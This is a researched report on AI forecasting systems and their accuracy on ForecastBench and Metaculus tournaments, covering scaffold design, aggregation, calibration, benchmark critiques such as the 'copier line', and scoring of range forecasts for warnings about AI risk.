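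A catch-all question covers an attack on hospitals as well as one on water systems, but its forecast doesn't help anyone decide what to do. If the chance of some AI disaster somewhere rises from 15 to 20 per cent, a water company still doesn't know which software to patch. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several AI models forecast broad catastrophes (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). It can show in close to real time that the overall danger is growing, but someone still has to find out why.

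The opposite approach is to break a worry into parts. Staff at INFER, as RAND's platform was then called, worked with officials to divide American competitiveness in AI into factors such as academic research, skilled people and innovation, then wrote questions about each (Tolchard, 2023, *How INFER enhances the connection between hard science and policy*). Each part is easier to assign to someone than the whole. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which splits AI risk into 24 kinds, experts also judged who should be responsible for dealing with it.

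Breaking a question into smaller ones may also improve the forecast. Bosse and colleagues had agents write three to five smaller questions for each of 500 larger ones and forecast the smaller ones first. The Brier score on the larger questions improved modestly, from 0.141 to 0.132. Some of the gain may have come from fresher news, because the agents researched the smaller questions two days later.

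Decomposition makes it easy to forget routes that aren't on the list, so an agency could also ask about the overall risk and compare the answers. Suppose forecasters give 15 per cent to any AI disaster of LEAP's size by 2031, and 11 per cent (an invented figure) to a disaster by at least one of the listed routes. The remaining 4 points are for routes that nobody has listed. The difference between two uncertain numbers is more uncertain than either, but if the gap grew from 4 points to 10, the agency would have good reason to look for new questions.

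It could also review past surprises. Once a year, staff could list the events that surprised them and check whether a question about each had been open at the time. For the June directive, they would find a question on the right subject with the wrong wording, which is easier to fix than a subject nobody thought of. The review would miss anything still secret. Like most lists of lessons learned, it would also tend to prepare people for a repeat of the last surprise.

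### Estimating what is missing

A method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake gives a rough idea of how long the list should be. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later take a second catch. If the second catch includes half of the marked fish, it probably includes about half of all the fish.

Question writers can do the same with dangers. Suppose one writer lists 60 developments that could matter and another, working separately, lists 50. They compare notes and find 30 on both lists. The second writer found 30 of the first writer's 60, or half. If that writer also found half of everything there was to find, the 50 developments on the second list are half of the total, so the total is about 100:

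Total ≈ (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the writers have listed 80 different developments (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 are missing from both lists. The method can't identify those 20 and only suggests that the search isn't finished.

The calculation assumes that one writer's list has no bearing on what the other is likely to think of. This is badly wrong for two language models, because they have learned from much the same text. Both will easily think of the dangers that people write about most, and neither will think of those that few people have written about. Bosse and colleagues found that language models asked for varied starting ideas tend to repeat themselves unless someone puts considerable effort into the instructions, so the researchers started from outside texts instead.

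Shared habits increase the overlap between two lists, which makes the formula underestimate the total. Suppose the true total is 150 developments. Two independent writers with lists of 60 and 50 would have about 20 in common (60 × 50 / 150), and the formula would give 150. Two similar models might have 30 in common because they both list the same famous dangers. The formula would then give 100. Since the two lists together cover 80 developments, the agency would believe it had missed 20 when it had missed 70.

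Human writers have the same problem to a lesser degree, since some dangers are obvious to everyone. It helps to choose people and sources that have little in common, such as a language model working from news reports and a retired water engineer working from memory. Someone still has to decide when two entries are the same, and treating "attack on a water utility" and "attack on a power station" as one development increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

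So the result is better evidence that the search is incomplete than that it is complete. If the two lists had only 10 entries in common, the estimate would be 300 developments, with 200 on neither list, and the agency should keep looking. If they had 45 in common, the estimate would be about 67, with only two missing. That might mean that the search was nearly complete, or that the lists overlapped because the agency had asked the same model twice.

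## How a language-model forecaster produces a probability

A chatbot can immediately give a probability for almost any event, using what it learned in training. Forecasting systems get better answers by running the same kind of model inside a scaffold, a program that makes it do research, forecast several times and correct the results. One of the strongest systems, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically tied with superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines the steps this system follows.

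### From question to evidence

To forecast whether an AI-assisted attack will cut off water to at least 100,000 people within six months, Cassi's system would first break the question into sub-questions, such as how often hackers have shut down a water supply and how fast utilities are patching their software. It turns these into search queries, fetches current material and filters it by relevance and date. The date filter keeps out stale news, but it could also remove a ten-year-old engineering report on an unfixed weakness, which might be the best evidence available.

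Good forecasters then look for a base rate. If attacks of this size had happened once in the past ten years (an invented figure), the chance of one in any six months would be about 5 per cent. The forecaster might raise that to 10 per cent because criminals have a new tool, or lower it because most utilities can switch to manual control. Calculating the base rate carefully seems to help. After an autumn 2025 tournament for automated forecasters, or bots, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that 40 per cent of the top 15 prize-winners said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7 per cent of the bottom half. About a third of the winners also had their bots look up similar questions that had already been settled, and none of the other respondents did.

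Cassi's system then has several models make forecasts. Another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

### A forecaster that keeps notes

Cassi's outline doesn't explain how a new document changes the number. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, describes this in detail for a system he first released in April 2026. The model works in a loop of up to ten steps. At each step it chooses an action, such as searching the web, opening a page, fetching a data series or submitting its answer. In the same reply it updates a short record called the belief state, which holds

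- a probability,
- a confidence level (low, medium or high),
- the main evidence for and against, and
- open questions to look into next.

The model also has to write down why its probability changed. Each search returns up to ten snippets, and the full pages go into files. The model chooses which files to open, and a cheaper model summarises them so that long pages don't fill the forecasting model's context.

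Murphy traces one run on the question of whether the website WorldAtlas would show the "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed that January. The forecast started at 50 per cent. It fell to 5 per cent after a first search suggested that attempts to rename places succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, then rose to 65 per cent when the model found the president's order and the news that Google Maps had changed its label. Six more steps of searching turned up nothing decisive. At the ninth step the model found that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which can take years to update, and it submitted 28 per cent. The site didn't make the change in time. Four other runs on the same question didn't find the detail about the images.

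Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, can be used to check such jumps. It multiplies the old odds by a ratio, which is how many times more likely the new evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Going from 5 to 65 per cent multiplies the odds by about 35, which seems far too much to get from a government order and another company's map. The model never calculated this ratio. Murphy says his system only resembles Bayesian updating, and the forecasts got worse when he made the calculation explicit.

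Murphy removed parts of the forecaster one at a time and reran it on 400 settled questions to see which parts mattered, using software to screen out pages published after the forecast date. Half the questions came from prediction platforms, where people ask about one-off events, and half from data series such as share prices. These are the results from the first version of his paper, on an index where guessing scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

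| System | Platform questions | Data-series questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.0 | 69.4 |
| No belief state | 78.8 | 63.8 |
| No web search | 81.3 | 68.2 |
| No tools for fetching data | 87.8 | 66.4 |
| All searches sent at once, not step by step | 86.3 | 53.7 |
| One answer with no research | 80.9 | 66.9 |

Searching step by step appeared to help most overall, but almost all of its benefit came from questions about data series. On platform questions, which are closer to what a warning office would ask, the belief state and web search mattered most. Without the belief state, the system did slightly worse on platform questions than a model that did no research.

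These figures need some caution because the index rewarded exaggerated confidence. It used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who believed an event was 70 per cent likely could expect 58 points for forecasting 70 per cent and 70 points for forecasting 100 per cent. The current revision bases the index on Brier scores and compares versions more carefully. The belief state now adds 3.0 points with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, but nothing with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Perhaps stronger models keep track of evidence well enough without being made to record it.

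### Combining the runs and correcting them

Because runs can differ so much, Murphy's system makes five and averages their forecasts. This helps under the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose two runs give 20 and 60 per cent, and the event doesn't happen. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20, but their average forecast of 40 per cent scores 0.16. The best single run can still score better than the average, but nobody knows beforehand which run that will be.

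Many systems average log-odds instead of probabilities. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 95 per cent has odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of about 2.94. This scale spreads out probabilities near 0 and 100 per cent, where small changes have a large effect on the odds. Going from 98 to 99 per cent, for example, roughly doubles them. Suppose four runs give 95 per cent and the fifth crashes, which the system records as 50 per cent. Averaging the probabilities gives 86 per cent, while averaging the log-odds gives 91. Even so, Murphy found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities.

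Pushing the average away from 50 per cent can help when forecasters know different things. Suppose two forecasters start at 50 per cent and each finds a different clue that multiplies the odds by four. Both forecast 80 per cent, so their average is also 80 per cent. Someone with both clues would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, which is the result of doubling the average log-odds. If both had found the same clue, 80 per cent would have been right. Runs of a single model often retrieve the same pages, so they justify only a small push.

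Pushing a combined forecast away from 50 per cent can move it in the wrong direction when the danger is rare. Suppose the base rate is 1 per cent, and two analysts each find a separate clue that multiplies the odds by ten. Each says about 9 per cent, though someone with both clues would say 50. Doubling the average log-odds lowers the forecast from 9 per cent to 1 per cent, which is the base rate again. A warning office should push the average away from the base rate instead, which gives the correct 50 per cent here.

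Most good systems let past results decide how far to push, using a method called Platt scaling:

corrected log-odds = a × raw log-odds + b

The developer chooses a and b to fit questions already settled. If a is above 1, forecasts move away from 50 per cent, and if it is below 1 they move towards it, while b shifts them all up or down. On Metaculus, this correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average. Murphy also fits a separate shift for each source of questions, because his system was overconfident on some and underconfident on others. Few questions about AI disasters have been settled, so a warning office would have to fit its correction to questions on other subjects, such as elections and share prices.

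There is less agreement on whether another model should read the runs and decide the forecast. Cassi does this, and so does *AIA Forecaster* (2025), whose "supervisor" agent reconciles conflicting forecasts. Murphy found that this worked worse than a simple average. A good model could have noticed that only one of the five map runs had information about the fixed images, whereas an average gives that run a fifth of the weight regardless of what information it had.

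### A better scaffold or a better model

Developers can also train the model on settled questions. The model makes a forecast, and the training program scores it against the outcome and adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. This teaches the model to gather and weigh evidence and to avoid overconfidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Foresight-32B, a fairly small model trained this way, had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions kept out of its training, against 0.211 for a much larger model from the same family without this training. Mantic trained an open-weight OpenAI model until it matched Gemini 3 Pro. Both results come from questions that had already been settled, where information about the outcome can leak in.

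So far, training has mostly helped smaller models catch up with the leading ones. That could still matter to a government that wants to use a forecaster with classified material. But the training rewards skill on the kinds of questions that are settled often, which don't include questions about AI disasters.

The best estimate of how much scaffolding helps comes from the autumn 2025 tournament. The top five bots beat a plain version of their underlying model by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's peer score, which compares forecasters who answered the same questions. New base models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was equivalent to around nine months of progress. The 5 to 11 point range implies about 6 to 12 months, and choosing the top five after the tournament probably overstates the benefit, since some of those bots were lucky.

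The estimate is also about a year old, and in July 2026 several people in the field told Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, that it was too low. But Murphy's result with GPT-5.4 suggests that at least some parts of a scaffold may stop helping as models improve. An agency buying a forecaster should therefore test it regularly against the newest model without a scaffold.

### What a warning office could do with cheap forecasts

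FutureSearch's system took five minutes to produce Alexander's $8 forecast about colds. Within two minutes it had started three helper agents and read 16 websites, and its final answer cited 212 sources. It gave a probability of 7 per cent, and a rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8 per cent. Murphy's system takes one to eight minutes per question, and five runs cost about 60 cents. The best bots in the Metaculus survey cost about $1.40 to run.

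At Murphy's price, an office could update 2,000 questions every day for about $460,000 a year. At $8 per forecast, it would cost $5.8 million. Human superforecasters would need weeks for a single round. Daily updates would show when the chance of an attack on water systems started to rise, and the office could ask the same question about every country or every large utility. The written beliefs may be even more useful than the numbers, because an analyst could compare yesterday's record with today's to see which document caused a change. Officials could also use the open questions in the record to decide what information to collect.

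Forecasts move even when nothing has happened. Murphy's five map runs had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. On a question that noisy, chance alone would typically put the average of five runs off by about 9 points (20/√5), so a 10-point rise overnight could be due to chance. If just 1 per cent of 2,000 questions jumped by chance each day, analysts would have 20 false leads every morning. The office could run those questions again, perhaps 20 times each, before anyone looked at them.

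### Known faults

The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with Preseen, reports that forecasting agents can't always open pages that people can read, particularly those built with JavaScript. He adds that they sometimes misapply the rules of probability, rely too much on their own reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters would make. He expects the page-reading problem to be fairly easy to fix and the others, which people also have, to be harder. Unreadable pages are especially dangerous for a warning office, because an agent that can't open a utility's incident notice may be unable to tell that there was an incident.

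Bots also confuse units, and they sometimes treat an open question as settled and submit a near-certain answer. One bot maker lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error. Many tournament winners therefore keep their forecasts within set limits. This protects their scores but hides differences between rare dangers. With a floor of 1 per cent, a one-in-10,000 risk and a one-in-200 risk would both be forecast at 1 per cent.

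Base rates have a related problem. Murphy gives his system a base rate for each type of data question, and the rate for tenfold spikes in armed conflict is 0.00. Starting there is nearly the best way to score well, because such spikes almost never happen. But a warning office would want to know about those spikes, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability that starts at exactly zero.

### People and models together

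People and models seem to forecast better together than apart. Schoenegger and colleagues found that people with a GPT-4 assistant forecast 24 to 28 per cent more accurately, whatever their skill, as Murphy notes. *AIA Forecaster* was less accurate than market prices on questions from busy prediction markets, but a combination of its forecasts and the prices was more accurate than the prices alone.

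Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value*, explain how a weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one. If g is the existing forecast and f is the model's, the combined forecast is

h = g + λ(f − g)

If a market gives 70 per cent, a model gives 55 per cent and the model's weight, λ, is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67 per cent. The best λ depends on whether the model has tended to differ from the market in the direction of the outcome. A model that is less accurate than the market still improves the combined forecast if its disagreements tend to correct the market's errors. If its disagreements are unrelated to those errors, the best λ is zero.

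The test used 4,974 settled questions. The best model's Brier score was about 25 per cent worse than that of the existing forecasts, which came from markets, crowds or statistical methods. But combining several models with the existing forecasts improved on those forecasts by 3.35 per cent. The corrections were larger where few people had traded or forecast, which would probably be true of many questions about AI risk. The models were older open-weight ones without search, so the gain might be bigger with current systems.

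Showing a model the existing forecast before it answered cut the value it added by roughly half. An office that wants a second opinion should therefore get the model's forecast before telling it what the analysts think.

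## How accurate the forecasters are on ordinary questions

So few questions about AI disasters have resolved that the evidence on accuracy comes from ordinary events such as elections, share prices and football results. On these, the best AI forecasters have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters over two years. How closely they match is disputed, and several parties to the dispute have a commercial interest in it. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, while FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell AI forecasts. Hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy them, according to The Straits Times.

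### How ForecastBench works

Every question on ForecastBench concerns something that hasn't happened when forecasts are due, so a model can't have learned the answer in training. The Forecasting Research Institute's software collects new questions every night from nine public sources (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025).

The template questions described earlier, which ForecastBench calls "dataset questions", use data series from five of the sources, such as share prices, US economic statistics and counts of protests. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 per cent by a given date. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

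"Market questions" come from the forecasting platforms Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and RAND's. They usually concern one-off events, and forecasters give a single probability. Each question comes with the platform's own probability from ten days before forecasts are due. On some platforms this is a crowd forecast rather than a market price, but it serves the same purpose.

The human baseline dates from July 2024. The institute gave 39 superforecasters nine days to make forecasts and assigned each of them 20 random questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Each question received about eight forecasts on average, and the institute scored the median.

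A system that enters in 2026 answers different questions from those the superforecasters answered, and some questions are harder than others. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For market questions, this is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If f is the forecast, m the price and o the outcome, the adjusted score is

S = (f − o)² − (m − o)²

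Suppose the market gives an event 60 per cent, a forecaster gives it 80 per cent, and the event happens. The forecaster's squared error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.16, so S is −0.12. A negative average S means the forecaster did better than the market.

The leaderboard converts these scores to the Brier Index, where guesswork scores 50 and perfection 100. For market questions the conversion is

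Index = (1 − √(S + C)) × 100

where S is now the forecaster's average and C is the market's average squared error over all the market questions. The overall result gives dataset and market questions equal weight.

### From a clear human lead to a near tie

In the 2024 comparison, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096. The median member of the public scored 0.121, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. The gap between the model and the superforecasters was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Claude's prompt included market prices, and the best model without them scored 0.136.

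According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the public's median forecast dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd in about a year, as better models joined. In January 2026 the best AI systems still trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year's progress at the recent rate. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

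AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity overall. The institute tested each system against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that, if two forecasters were equally good, luck would produce a gap in accuracy at least as large as the one observed 41 per cent of the time.

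A small sample can hide a real difference, so that doesn't prove equality. The institute said its results fitted parity better than an AI lead. But it also reported that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for any AI. Market questions are the harder test of judgement, since a model can answer many dataset questions by looking up numbers and working out a base rate.

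### A human baseline from 2024

The institute declared a tie between AI systems and superforecasters who had last competed two years earlier. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the institute was comparing steadily improving machines with a snapshot of superforecasters "working largely alone, with minimal updating". "Largely alone" is too strong, because the superforecasters also had a group stage. "Minimal updating" is fair, but ForecastBench also takes only one round of forecasts from each AI system on a set of questions.

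The age of the human forecasts matters less than whether the difficulty adjustment puts questions from 2024 and 2026 on the same scale. An author writing under the name Dominus (2026) checked this in *The Copier Line*, using the institute's public data. Forecasters tend to improve on the market price more when it is near 50 per cent, so a different mix of questions could have inflated the humans' score. Correcting for the mix moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

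The adjustment also assumes that market prices are as accurate now as they were in 2024. If they have become more accurate, perhaps because AI systems now trade in these markets, then beating the market by a given margin takes more skill in 2026 than it did in 2024, and the comparison understates the AI systems' skill.

The small number of human forecasts is a bigger problem. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and these count for as much in the overall score as their 521 resolved dataset forecasts. On those 57, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. The 95 per cent interval for their lead over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, which is from almost nothing to about twice the measured lead. A few surprising outcomes could have changed the ranking.

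The index can also mislead when compared over time. The superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions in April 2026 and 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. C had risen by more than a third because the newer questions were harder for the market, and this rise lowered everyone's index.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the benchmark often puts a single model at a disadvantage by comparing it with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This applies less to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

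The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions. No results from it had appeared by early December.

### Building for the test

Developers know where ForecastBench's questions come from, and the code is public, so they can build a tool for each data source and tune it on earlier rounds. This is legitimate but may not help with other kinds of questions. Cassi told the institute that its improvements since January included better use of relevant data sources.

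In a Metaculus tournament that ran from January to April 2026, Cassi's bot came sixth of 173 bots. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and all ten finished ahead of it on those. Cassi has since updated its system, so this doesn't discredit its later ForecastBench result, but it does suggest that a near tie on one test is weak evidence of a tie on another.

### Repeating the market price

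A system could also do well on market questions by repeating the market price given in its prompt. The institute had earlier found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Good Judgment complained in July that the parity announcement ignored this finding. Cassi uses the price openly. When its forecast differs a lot from the market price, another model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this improved the score by nearly 0.01 Brier points.

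In August 2026 Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the price from the prompt unchanged would score 70.93 on the Brier Index. Dominus calls this score the copier line. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored at or below it. The superforecasters, who had also received the prices, scored 4.67 points above the line, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 points above it.

Dominus then tested a larger set of 527 entries one at a time and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. The test uses the adjusted score, which subtracts the market price on the due date, ten days newer than the price in the prompts. The post describes the 442 as doing worse than the price in their prompts, but an entry that simply copied that price would probably do slightly worse than the newer one, so some of the 442 may be no worse than copiers. The count of 204 out of 273 is the fairer measure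 of how many entries added nothing.

With 527 entries, a few could beat the market by luck. Dominus estimated that 90 of them could plausibly have been exactly as good as the market, in which case about two would appear to beat it by chance. The two that did were Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Neither result was significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

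Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction, because the institute and Good Judgment had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the obvious comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute chose its system for being at the top of the leaderboard. That ranking presumably rested on many of the same questions, so a system that had just been lucky on them would also have been chosen.

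Much of the accuracy of ordinary models clearly comes from the market prices they are given. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the price on identical questions. The median run scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50 per cent, and 68.1 with it, which is still below the copier line. These models lack the research tools of the best entries. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) also tested models without search, giving four Claude models only the questions from Polymarket. Their Brier scores were only 0.024 to 0.033 points better than always giving the base rate, and newer versions did no better than older ones.

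Other tests also suggest that AI struggles to improve on a good market. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research covering 25 rounds of ForecastBench, estimates that leading models added almost no information to the market price, and that superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the only round with human data. The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on decisions about US interest rates. Good Judgment reports that the AI matched the market and that its written reasoning relied heavily on market trackers.

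Good Judgment also says that superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they were at 100 per cent while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but one success is little evidence that such confidence improves scores overall. Compared with a market at 92 per cent, a forecast of 100 improves the Brier score by 0.0064 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.1536 if it doesn't, so one miss would cancel 24 such successes.

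Traders can show more directly that AI can beat a market. FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi grew by 6 per cent from $100,000 between June and September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. But newspapers write about the most successful traders and seldom about those who lost money with similar tools.

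The institute has not publicly disputed the copier line, as far as anyone has reported. When Dominus asked about the scoring, it said the due-date price is the right comparison because entries on the main leaderboard have research tools. It had also disclosed that prices help models, and it publishes a separate leaderboard that excludes models given prices. Dominus's complaint is mainly about how other people quote the headline number.

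For a warning office, the copying problem matters more than the exact ranking. Most questions about AI risk, such as whether a particular company's model is deceiving its testers, have no busy market. A system that gets most of its accuracy from market prices would lose that accuracy on these questions. The office should therefore ask suppliers for results on questions where their systems had no access to market prices.

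### Bots against professionals

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments come closer to this. Metaculus staff write the questions or take them from the platform, and ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using only the questions that the Pros don't answer, then combines their forecasts into a team. This removes much of the luck from the selection, because a bot that was lucky on one set of questions is no more likely to be lucky on the other. The bots can still search for outside markets on the same events, so some copying is still possible.

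The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. If the Pros gave the outcome 70 per cent, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 57 per cent, and a score of −1.25 means about 69 per cent.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
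|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement until the middle of 2025, and then nearly closed the gap with the Pros. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". That was out of date by September, when Wilson (2026) published the spring result in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The 95 per cent interval for the bots' score relative to the Pros' ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been slightly better or noticeably worse. The Pros did better on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Metaculus warned readers not to call the result a tie.

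Wilson (2026) reported the latest scores on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The Pros' lead of 0.26 points was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). Even so, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Combining all 274 summer bots gave a score of −12.08, far worse than the top ten alone, so adding more forecasters doesn't always help.

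In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. That projection covered only standard models given a common prompt, while the tournament also includes specialised systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts the standard models about six months behind the specialised ones.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a more open contest, in which hundreds of people and bots forecast the same topical questions for about four months. In September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. A year earlier, a simple bot that Metaculus ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 37th of 551 entrants, and also 37th among the 51 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

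The Cup was a weaker test of human skill than FutureEval, because the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. It also awards the most points to whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which favours bots because they can check every question every morning, unlike a hobbyist with a job. Frequent checking is useful for early warning, but it can raise a bot's score without the bot having better judgement.

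Luck probably had a lot to do with the exact order. The Hindustan Times doesn't give the number of questions, which anyone would need to work out how much of the result was chance. The standings also changed late in the contest. A leaderboard from 20 August in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) had AI systems first, fourth and fifth, but FutureSearch, which finished fifth, was not yet in the top five. Preseen came third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in the summer.

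The winner, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Either good forecasting systems are now cheap to build, or the best ones are so close in accuracy that luck decides between them, or both. The next Metaculus Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

The Cup changed some minds about AI in general. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close.

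### What ordinary questions leave out

All of these tests favour questions that settle quickly. ForecastBench includes forecasts up to ten years ahead, but only resolved questions can be scored against actual outcomes. The 2024 comparison with superforecasters went no further than 180 days, and the FutureEval questions in spring 2026 all settled by May, whereas legislatures need much longer warnings.

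The events also tend to be ones that people already measure or bet on. Good Judgment complains that even some market questions are really database questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100 per cent, so traders already considered them nearly settled. A forecaster can score well on those questions without noticing anything new.

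Public questions come with public evidence, while hackers and plotting executives hide theirs. Average scores also reveal little about rare events or sudden growth.

Forecasters may also need to judge several events together. A water shortage might require both a successful attack and the failure of manual controls, and the two might have a common cause, such as poor maintenance. In 2024 Karger and colleagues tested pairs of events and found that the best model had a Brier score of 0.130. The superforecasters would have scored 0.076 even if the events in each pair were assumed to be unrelated. Those models are now old, and the gap may have closed as it has elsewhere. But Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tried AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, they again did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

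## Forecasting AI progress and rare disasters

Questions about AI risk differ from most tournament questions in two ways. Many concern something that is growing fast, so a small error in the estimated growth rate soon produces a large error in the forecast. Attacks that double every four months increase 64-fold in two years, compared with 16-fold if they double every six months. Other questions concern disasters that have never happened and probably won't happen this year. A forecaster can do well on elections and share prices and still do badly on these two kinds of question.

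### Scoring a range of values

A yes-or-no question, such as whether there will be more than 100 AI-assisted attacks on utilities next year, covers only one threshold. An office planning for growth in attacks also needs to know whether to prepare for 150 or 5,000, so it would ask for a range. Researchers often ask a forecaster for five values. The first is a number that the outcome has a 10 per cent chance of falling below, and the others do the same for 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent.

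The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole range. For any threshold z, the range implies a probability F(z) that the outcome will be no higher than z. CRPS takes the squared error of that probability at every threshold and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the outcome, and 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when the threshold z is at or above y and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier score over every yes-or-no question of the form "Will the number be at most z?" Lower scores are again better.

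Suppose two forecasters both give a 50 per cent chance of more than 100 attacks, but the first puts the 90th percentile at 200 and the second puts it at 2,000. If 80 attacks happen, both have a Brier score of 0.25 on the question about 100. But the second forecaster also gave too much probability to 500 attacks and to 1,000, and CRPS includes those errors. The penalty at the 90th percentile is a tenth of the gap when the forecast is too high and nine-tenths when it is too low. The first forecaster's penalty is therefore 12 (0.1 × 120) and the second's is 192 (0.1 × 1,920). If 1,500 attacks had happened, the first's penalty would have been 1,170 and the second's 50.

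### Stronger models, worse ranges

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) used CRPS to compare 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests, and calculated the rank correlation between capability and forecasting accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that stronger models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

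To be sure that no model had seen the answers, the team built a benchmark from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities and fight wars. AI players compete, and software freezes the game at a chosen turn. The model being tested receives a report of about 350 lines on each civilisation's money, land, cities and technology, with a log of events. It forecasts quantities such as the size of a treasury at seven later points in the game.

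Stronger models forecast better at the nearest point (a correlation of 0.67) but worse at the furthest (−0.42). On yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, scored with the Brier score, stronger models did better (0.45). The question format doesn't explain the reversal, because when the team converted the ranges into yes-or-no forecasts, those also improved with capability.

The problem was that stronger models raised their 90th-percentile forecasts to follow a growing treasury but left their 10th-percentile forecasts roughly where weaker models put them. When a war or conquest then ended the growth, the outcome was far below the 90th-percentile forecast. Treasuries fell by more than 40 per cent from their peak in 91 per cent of the worlds. Stronger models did worse on all four quantities that often fall and better on the two that don't, one of which is the number of technologies a civilisation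 knows. But treasuries accounted for much of this effect. The correlation for the other three quantities that often fall was −0.26, which is not statistically significant, so the game alone is modest evidence.

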